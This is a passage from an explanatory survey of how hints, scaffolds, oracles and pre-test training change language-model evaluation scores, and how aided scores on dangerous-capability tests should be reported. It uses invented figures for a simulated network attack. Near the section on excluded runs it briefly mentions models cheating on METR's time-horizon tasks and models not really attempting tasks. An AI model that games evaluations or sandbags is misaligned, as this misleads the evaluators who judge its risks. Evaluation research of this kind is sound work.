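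Guessing could explain part of the result for analogies. A model that can't solve analogies will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but almost never write it, so it would have a large demand gap with no hidden ability. The word problems show how this can happen. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more, so the coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other wrong answers a higher probability than either. One small Pythia model's demand gap was infinite, so Hu and Frank left it off their graph.

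The other two areas don't have this problem. Both grammar tests offer two choices, so guessing gives 50%. The word prediction test uses the probability of the right word and doesn't offer a list. The evidence from word prediction is fairly strong, but the grammar result only just reached the usual significance threshold. Hu and Frank also used only one prompt for each of the questions about language.

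*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It used the n-back task, a memory test in which the model has to say whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The weaker models also did worse on a measure of whether they understood the task, so their low scores didn't come only from poor memory.

### When the simpler test hides more

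Later researchers confirmed that small models struggle with questions about language, but also found cases where large models do better on the question than on the supposedly simpler test. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not.

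Every model did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. When he asked the models which sentence was better, small ones did much worse, and accuracy rose gradually with size, as Hu and Frank would predict. But three of the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked than when he compared their probabilities. The best of them, with 31 billion parameters, chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time when asked.

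Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capital letters or bold type unless the conversation already contains them, so both sentences have a low probability and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. A model that is asked about the sentences only has to read the emphasis. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis with random symbols that a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more when comparing probabilities than when asking the model, and the number of cases in which asking did significantly better rose from five to twelve.

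*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that asking models questions generally worked better than using their probabilities in tests of implied meaning, such as whether "some" suggests "not all".

The best format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one format, the model saw all the options and chose a letter. In the other, it saw only the question, and the researchers measured the probability it gave each answer. On ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with probabilities. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short story continues, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with probabilities. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed these differences but usually didn't remove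 them.

Many of the science questions ask "which of the following" and make little sense without the options, so an evaluator can't choose one format as the low-demand test for every task. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, notes that tests in which models write their own answers tend to be less informative for small base models. That is a good reason to use multiple choice with small models, though either format may still favor some sizes over others.

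### Partial solutions within a model family

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that help can affect models evenly. The researchers gave models different amounts of a worked solution, either showing only the first part or hiding some of the words at random. They tested four families of chat models and a series of models called Delphi, trained with different amounts of compute.

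Scores rose smoothly as the researchers revealed more of the solution, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. Ignoring the upper and lower limits in their full formula, the pattern was roughly:

log odds of success = a × model scale + b × amount of solution shown + c

Model scale here is the logarithm of either parameter count or training compute. The numbers a, b and c are the same for every model in a family on a given benchmark, so the same hint adds the same amount to each model's log odds.

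Suppose a hint adds 2 to the log-odds of success for both a small model and a larger one. If the small model succeeded 1% of the time without the hint, it would succeed about 7% of the time with it, while the larger one would go from 10% to 45%, so the gap between them would grow from 9 percentage points to 38. This is why van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints made similar models easier to tell apart while mostly keeping them in the same order. On difficult mathematics and general-knowledge questions, one attempt with a hint ranked similar models about as accurately as five attempts without one.

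The formula's predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average, while separate curves for each model and each hint level were off by less than 2. The assumption that help has an equal effect is therefore a good approximation within these families, but not exact.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used the formula to predict how larger models would score without help. For one prediction, they let a stronger model influence each word the smaller models wrote, and used only Delphi models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. They predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to within 3 points. A standard forecast from the same smaller models' unaided scores missed by 13 points. Aided scores can therefore help predict unaided ones, at least within a family whose members share a training method. This doesn't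 show that a hint would raise Qwen's scores as much as Gemma's.

Smooth averages can also hide uneven effects on individual problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer parts of a worked solution. On 68–75% of problems, the model succeeded with one length of hint but failed with a slightly longer one. The paper suggests that the extra steps sometimes distracted it. Average scores don't always rise smoothly either. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model the opening of a larger model's answer. Its accuracy in mathematics rose steadily with longer hints, but in programming, hints shorter than about 40% of the answer gave no reliable gain. An evaluator who tries only one length of hint on a few problems may get a misleading comparison.

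*Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested models with correct and incorrect hints, and both kinds changed Gemini's results more than GPT-4o's. Correct hints helped most on benchmarks where unaided scores were low, partly because high scores leave less room for improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92.47% on one mathematics benchmark without hints, so no hint could have added more than about 7.5 points.

### Perfect help in three simple games

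*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of oracle help on the same models. It used three games in which a computer can work out the best move at any point. In the first, the agent deletes items from a list, and each deletion changes the positions of the items after it. In the second, it searches a branching structure for a number, and in the third, it crosses a grid with holes.

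The researchers gave the agents three kinds of help. A planning oracle described a good next step, and a state oracle reported the current position, such as what was left of the list. The third kind, history pruning, deleted the record of earlier steps and left only the state oracle's report.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Without help, the larger models succeeded more often, so they had less room to improve. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that succeeds 30% of the time can gain up to 70. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the larger models longer tasks, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time without help. In the grid game, the larger models never did that badly, so they matched them at about 75%.

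Planning help raised scores by about the same amount at every model size. The state oracle tended to help the larger models more. History pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion.

Matching the success rates meant giving the larger models longer games, which may be why they benefited more from a report of the current state. A longer game gives the agent more changes to keep track of, so the report may be more useful whatever the model's size. Testing one model on games of several lengths could check this. The result for pruning is harder to explain by game length, because a longer record should contain more distractions and make pruning more useful.

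The effect of pruning also depended on the game. In the list game, it helped every size of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the harm to the larger Qwen3 models must have come from the other games. GPT-4o, a much larger model, began to do worse with pruning even in the list game. This supports the finding that pruning can hurt larger models, but the researchers tested Gemma 3 and GPT-4o only on that game. Pruning also removed the agent's own earlier reasoning. Larger models may have lost more because their reasoning was more useful, although the experiment didn't test this.

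### Supplying the plan and the facts

Models can still perform very differently when an evaluator tells them exactly what to do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to decide what to do next, so the test measured only how well it carried out the steps.

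The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect at the first step, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

Small differences in accuracy at each step can produce large differences over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is:

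H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. An evaluator who supplies the plan and tests one step will see little difference between them. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models still failed on long puzzles when given an algorithm. Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures come from errors in carrying out the steps rather than from an inability to reason.

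The formula is too simple, because the real models' accuracy also fell as they went along. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with either correct or incorrect ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models were more accurate at the hundredth turn, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Models made more mistakes when the earlier answers included errors, and this was true even of the models with more than 200 billion parameters.

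Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected in this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Correcting those answers would therefore greatly help a model that answers immediately, but barely help one from the same family that reasons first. An evaluator who compares models only by size would miss this difference.

Removing the earlier record also reduced the problem for models that didn't reason first. This may partly explain why history pruning helped the smaller models in Rakhsha and colleagues' games. The larger models played longer games but succeeded equally often, so a smaller share of the steps in their record was probably wrong.

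### Three scaffolds and five models

Scaffolds provide a less direct kind of help. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether stronger models depend on them less. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that can involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its first level and 86 from the harder second level, with three attempts at each question.

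The simplest scaffold, ReAct, was a single loop in which the model alternated between thinking and using tools. In the second, the same model played a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that checked the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. These were the success rates at level 2, leaving out runs ended by a software defect:

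| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace predicted that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps between scaffolds. At level 1, the three Claude models fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all five models, at 28 points, and Starace concluded that the prediction had failed.

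The choice of scale doesn't explain this result, because Opus gained more than Haiku on all three measures. Moving from ReAct to the planner, actor and rater raised Opus's score by 28 points, or 1.4 in log odds, and removed 63% of its failures. The same change raised Haiku's score by 19 points, or 0.8 in log odds, and removed 28% of its failures.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a text editor and a search tool but no browser. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools. Starace acknowledges that only the other two scaffolds allow a clean comparison of structure.

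The level 2 difference between the two scaffolds with the same tools was about 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. The strongest Claude model was the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace had predicted. Gemini fits this pattern less well, because it scored about 11 points higher when it planned first. The differences for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 were small enough that they could be due to chance.

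The software defect makes the 28-point gap less certain too. It ended 314 runs, all with Claude models and mostly at level 2. If these runs count as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points. The 28-point figure excludes them, which assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the others. But the defect occurred after the software had deleted earlier web addresses to save space, which probably happened more often in long, difficult runs. The real gap could therefore be between 14 and 28 points.

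Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that asks for a written plan may partly replace that reasoning. The gaps could shrink with reasoning on, as errors did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but Starace did not test this.

At level 1, Haiku's success rate was 46% with ReAct but only 23% when it had to plan first. The planning scaffold makes the model follow a plan it wrote before seeing any search results or files, and a weak model's plan may be worse than none. The planning oracle in Rakhsha and colleagues' games, by contrast, gives the model correct information.

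### Removing a demand or adding material

The results may conflict because the researchers studied two different kinds of help. Some help removes a demand, for example by measuring a model's probabilities instead of asking it a question. This should benefit small models most, because they struggle most with the demand. Other help adds material the model must use, such as a worked solution, and may benefit larger models more because they are better at using it.

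The gains from help differed across models. Small models gained most from Hu and Frank's lower-demand tests, and history pruning helped the smaller models in the games. The state oracle, which added information, helped the larger ones more. In Huang and colleagues' test with altered mathematics problems, worked solutions also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than they helped a small model specialised in mathematics.

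But the explanation doesn't fit every result. Planning help added information but was about equally useful at every size. Van Adrichem and colleagues' partial solutions also added material but had a roughly even effect in log odds. Starace's clean comparison gives little reason to think that stronger models benefit more from an elaborate scaffold. Some help also belongs to both kinds. A report of the current state gives the agent more to read but saves it from working out the state from earlier steps.

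It is more useful to ask how often a model lacks what the help provides, and how often it can make use of it. Consider the second step of the three-step task, in which an agent has to find the program with a flaw and then exploit it. Suppose the evaluator names the program. The agent's success rate at this step rises from

chance of finding the program × chance of exploiting the flaw

to just the chance of exploiting the flaw. Here are invented figures for three agents:

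| Agent | Finds the program | Exploits the flaw | Success without the hint | Success with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 95% |

The small agent usually needs the hint but often can't use it, whereas the large agent seldom needs help it could nearly always use. Which agent gains the most depends on the measure. The medium agent gains the most in percentage points, 36 compared with 18 for the small agent and 9.5 for the large one. The small agent gains the most in log odds, 2.5 compared with 1.6 for the medium agent and 1.2 for the large one. The hint eliminates the largest share of failures for the large agent, 66% compared with 47% for the medium agent and 18% for the small one.

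All three agents received the same hint, and each gained the most on a different measure. Comparing their gains can't show whether an agent that benefited little didn't need the hint or couldn't use it. To find out, the evaluator would have to test separately how often each agent finds the program by itself and how often it can exploit the flaw once it knows where to look.

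## How to report scores obtained with help

An aided score means little to readers who don't know what the help was. On the three-step task, an evaluator could report "72% with help" after repairing a faulty command line or after giving the model administrator's rights. Evaluators need to publish enough detail for readers to work out which work the model did and which the evaluator did.

### What readers need to know

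Here is a minimal report for the three-step task, with some invented details filled in:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unaided score | 14 of 1,000 runs, or 1.4% |
| Aided score | 720 of 1,000 runs, or 72% |
| Exact help, and when the agent gets it | Administrator's rights, as soon as the agent finds the password |
| Who wrote the help | The engineer who built the network and knew the solution |
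| Budget | One attempt per run, at most 2 million tokens and three hours, with or without help |
| Tasks and uncertainty | One network, with 95% intervals of 0.8–2.3% and 69–75% |
| Model and set-up | Exact model version, reasoning setting, scaffold version, tools and safeguards |
| Date | The days on which the runs took place |
| Runs left out | None |

Readers need to know who wrote the help because someone who knows the answer can give it away by accident. Suppose an agent has to find a flaw that an engineer planted in one of a hundred programs. A colleague who hasn't seen the solution might suggest looking at the wrong program, but the engineer won't. If the agent succeeds with the colleague's advice, it could probably succeed with an ordinary partner. Success with the engineer's advice shows only what the agent can do after somebody else has solved the hardest part.

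The timing of help can also reveal the answer. Suppose a model guesses at yes-or-no questions and gets half right. If the evaluator asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, and the model changes its answer whenever asked, it will score 100%. "Are you sure?" contains no information about the subject, so a report that quoted it without saying when it was asked would make the help look harmless. The evaluator could avoid the problem by asking it after every answer.

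The aided and unaided runs should have the same total budget, unlike those in Cybench. Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting how many steps and tokens each model used and how long it took. They would call one model strictly better only if it did better on correctness and on all of these measures. Many comparisons would have no winner under this standard, but readers could decide whether a few more successes are worth ten times the tokens or time.

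The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. Twenty runs on each task give 200 runs and a score of 50%. If the evaluator treats these runs as 200 separate tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the score, is 3.5 percentage points. But the runs on each task all gave the same result, so the evaluator has only ten results for predicting the score on new tasks, and the standard error is about 16 points. The narrow intervals in the table above have the same limitation because they describe a single network.

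Evaluators should also say which runs they left out and why. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Harding and Sharadin discard outputs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task, and they recommend fixing the test for "trying" before seeing the results. They also warn against relying on a success rate when few outputs remain. If a model attempts only five of 200 tasks and completes four, it succeeds 80% of the time when it tries and 2% overall. With only five attempts, the 80% is a shaky estimate of the model's ability, and a customer should expect the 2%. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring and reporting how often a model tries, which would let readers see both rates.

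### Why the date and version matter

Many published tests leave out even basic details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. They used an AI model to sort 112,303 records, mostly from 2022 to April 2026, and kept 18,574 papers. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the strongest model in the paper with the best one publicly available when the test took place, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks.

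The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available on the index. This gap grew by about 4 points a year because researchers moved to newer models more slowly than companies released them. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit is good evidence that researchers usually test models some way behind the best, but much weaker evidence of how far behind, mainly because most papers don't say when the tests took place. They searched the full text of 4,757 papers and found a test date in only 18.4%. When a paper gave no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a year, and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those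 papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of programming papers did.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers said only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on several models, and the audit treated these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. Two human coders agreed on the main model in only 72% of a sample of 177 papers.

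Papers rarely described how they had set up the model either. Of 524 papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 111 said whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

These omissions could matter a lot if several weak settings occur together. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, the model keeps only 39% of it. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example from a programming benchmark, where nine downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But they estimated six of the nine effects from related experiments, and the other three include a change of model, so the example shows how losses could compound but doesn't measure them. They also didn't rerun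 any of the papers' tests with better models, nor did they find that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones.

VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist. Its items include the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and number of runs. An editor would reject a paper that failed any of three items: the exact version, whether the tested model suits the paper's claim, and the reasoning mode. The full specification instead uses the version and the test date. The date seems worth requiring, given how much the missing dates affected the audit.

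The checklist would improve most reports, but it has no separate item for task-specific help. An author could describe a hint under "prompting strategy" without saying who wrote it or whether that person knew the answer. Anyone who uses the checklist for aided scores would need to add those two facts.

### Three rules for comparing models

Complete reports still leave open how to compare two models fairly. There are three common rules:

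| Rule | Question it answers | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| The same set-up for every model | Which model does best in this set-up? | Those most like the models its designers worked with |
| The same tuning effort for each model | Which model does best after a fixed amount of work? | Those that improve quickly, or that the evaluator already knows well |
| The best set-up found for each model | What is the most that anyone has got each model to do? | Those on which people have spent the most time and money |

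The choice of rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 40% in a shared scaffold and model B scores 30%. An evaluator then tries ten set-ups for each, and the best ones give A 45% and B 47%. A's developer has tried 200 set-ups and reached 60%, but nobody has done more work on B. A leads by 10 points in the shared scaffold, trails by 2 when each model gets ten set-ups, and leads by 13 when each model's best known score is used.

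HELM, a widely used framework for testing language models, gives every model the same prompts. According to Harding and Sharadin, its creators, Liang and colleagues, deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations" and argued that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. They imagine Kevin, the vase expert, competing with Elyna, who may be able to spot forgeries only while humming show tunes. If the test forbids humming, Kevin will win even if Elyna is the better judge when she can hum.

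They therefore prefer the third rule. It is the right one for estimating ability, but nobody can try every set-up, so the "best" score depends on how hard people have looked. A model that has been public for a year has an advantage over one released last week, and a company can search more thoroughly with its own model than with a competitor's.

Searching for the best set-up also inflates scores by luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten set-ups, and an evaluator tests each one on 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58%. With 200 set-ups it will average about 64%, although none is better than the others. Using separate tasks for tuning and scoring avoids this. The report should also say how many set-ups the evaluator tried for each model, including unsuccessful ones.

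Giving every model equal effort seems a reasonable compromise. Evaluators can measure effort in different ways, such as two days of work on each model, 20 prompts for each, or the same spending on computing. But someone who has worked with Claude for years will make more progress in two days with Claude than with an unfamiliar model. Equal effort therefore works best when the procedure is so standardised that the evaluator's experience hardly matters. Training every model on the same examples comes close to this.

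### Training every model before the test

Developers sometimes train a language model on material resembling a benchmark's tasks, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. This is legitimate as long as the material doesn't include the test questions themselves, but one family of models may appear better than another only because it had more of this training. The researchers correct for this by training every model on the same task-related examples before testing it.

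When they did this, old and new models followed the same relationship between scale and accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale than before. Most of the apparently sudden jumps in ability in larger models also disappeared. This is consistent with Hu and Frank's finding that task demands can hide what small models know, although the training may also have taught the small models something new.

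Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the idea on 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained every model separately on the same examples with the same three learning rates. They kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set, which gave them 1,464 trained models.

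They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time. Tau is 1 if two benchmarks always put the same model ahead, and 0 if they agree half the time. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models without the training and about 88% with it, on average. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Without the training, different benchmarks ranked even models of the same family in very different orders.

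Rankings can be consistent and still be wrong. After the training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and earlier studies had linked the main factor in benchmark scores to the amount of computing used to train a model. The procedure may therefore remove real differences along with unequal practice. A model whose developer spent months teaching it mathematics is better at mathematics, even if a competitor could catch up with the same teaching.

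The main objection is that the trained score measures how ready a model is to learn. Suppose one model scores 70% before training and 80% afterwards, while another rises from 50% to 85%. A company that plans to train its own version should choose the second, but someone who wants to use a model without further training should choose the first. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction, calling what they measure "model potential" and saying that direct testing is still useful for judging how a model performs as it is.

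They also found evidence that the training didn't simply create the new ranking. Base models that predicted text better before the training tended to do better on the benchmarks after it, so the models must have already differed in some way that affected their results. But this doesn't show that each model could already do the tasks.

Suitable training examples are also hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some tests, such as AIME, have no official training examples, and MMLU's are mostly about reading comprehension.

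Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with an answer. A short round of reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question many times without seeing the correct answer, and training rewards it for giving its most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the right answer will be the most common and training will reinforce it. But if it makes the same mistake 45% of the time, training will reinforce that mistake.

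Changing the first example changed the results by less than 1%. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half the questions and tested them on the rest, with nearly the same results. Apart from the single example, the model gets no outside answers, so a gain is better evidence of an existing ability than a gain from worked solutions would be.

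Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. Those versions led by 27 points on average in published scores, but the lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel's training. Some of the original gap may have come from differences in how the papers ran their tests. One version that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept a clear lead, which suggests that it had gained more than familiarity with the task.

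The strongest argument for training models before testing them may be its effect on developers. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a benchmark as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores. With ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the evaluator first gives every model the same preparation, the game has one stable outcome, which ranks the models by underlying quality. The proof covers a simplified game, but the reasoning is plausible because a developer gains less from practice that its competitors will also get.

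The method isn't yet practical for most of the tests evaluators use to judge danger. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 1,000 training examples for each benchmark, and most of their benchmarks were multiple choice. Nobody has a thousand worked examples of a 32-step attack on a network. Outside evaluators also can't freely train most of the strongest models, because the companies that own them don't release the weights.

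### What industry guidance asks

The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to elicit a model's abilities properly, use consistent testing procedures across models, include suitable baselines, account for statistical uncertainty and distinguish refusals from failures of ability. It also recommends that companies divide responsibility between the people who assess a model and those who develop it. This matters for aided scores because a developer's own staff may have reasons to prefer a high or a low figure.

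The first two requests can conflict, because proper elicitation may require a different set-up for each model. The conflict matters most in what the forum calls a relative capability assessment, in which a company judges a new model safe because it does worse than one already considered safe. Suppose the old model scores 60% in a scaffold built for it, and the new one scores 55% in the same scaffold but 65% in its own. Testing both in the old model's scaffold would make the new model look safer even though it is more capable. Here the company should give the new model the best set-up it can find, and also report its score in the shared scaffold.

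The forum also describes bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model can do the thing that experts think would otherwise stop an attacker. In the three-step task, the bottleneck would be the second step, at which the agent succeeds 2% of the time. If a company reported the aided score of 72% instead, it would be reporting only the agent's success at the other two steps.

In a third kind of assessment, threat simulation, people might try to carry out a large part of an attack with and without the model. The participants then provide the help, so the report should describe their skills as carefully as it would describe a hint.

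### A worked report

Here is an invented comparison of a small model from one family and a large model from another. The evaluators built 200 simulated networks, each with the same three steps but a different flaw. They used the same scaffold throughout and gave each model one attempt per network at each level of help, with at most 2 million tokens whether or not it had help. The engineers who built the networks wrote the help and knew the solutions. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals:

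| Help | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% (2–8%) | 30% (24–37%) |
| A list of the three steps | 6% (3–10%) | 35% (29–42%) |
| The name of the program with the flaw | 25% (20–31%) | 52% (45–59%) |
| Administrator's rights | 60% (53–67%) | 68% (61–74%) |

The data support this sentence:

In this scaffold, with one attempt and up to 2 million tokens, the large model completed 30% of the attacks without help and 68% when the evaluators supplied administrator rights, while the small model completed 4% and 60%.

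They don't support this one:

The small model is nearly as good at attacking networks as the large one and just needs a little help.

The scores in the last row are close because the evaluators removed the step at which the models differed most. The remaining difference of 8 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 if the two sets of runs are independent. But that interval is also consistent with a substantial lead for the large model, so the models may not be equally good at the other two steps.

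These results also don't show that larger models are better at these attacks. The two models come from different families, so the difference could be due to training, size or both. To study the effect of size, the evaluators would need to test several sizes from each family. The data also don't show which model benefits more from learning the program's name. The large model gains 22 points and the small one 21, but the small model gains more in log odds.

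Even the phrase "matched budgets" needs an explanation. Suppose the large model costs ten times as much per token, so an attacker could make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the small model has the same 4% chance on every network and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once on about 34% of them, slightly more than the large model's 30%. But if it always succeeds on eight networks and never on the other 192, ten attempts will still give 4%. The table doesn't show which case is true, because each model had only one attempt per network. To say which model offers an attacker more for the same money, the evaluators would have to run the small model several more times on each network without help.
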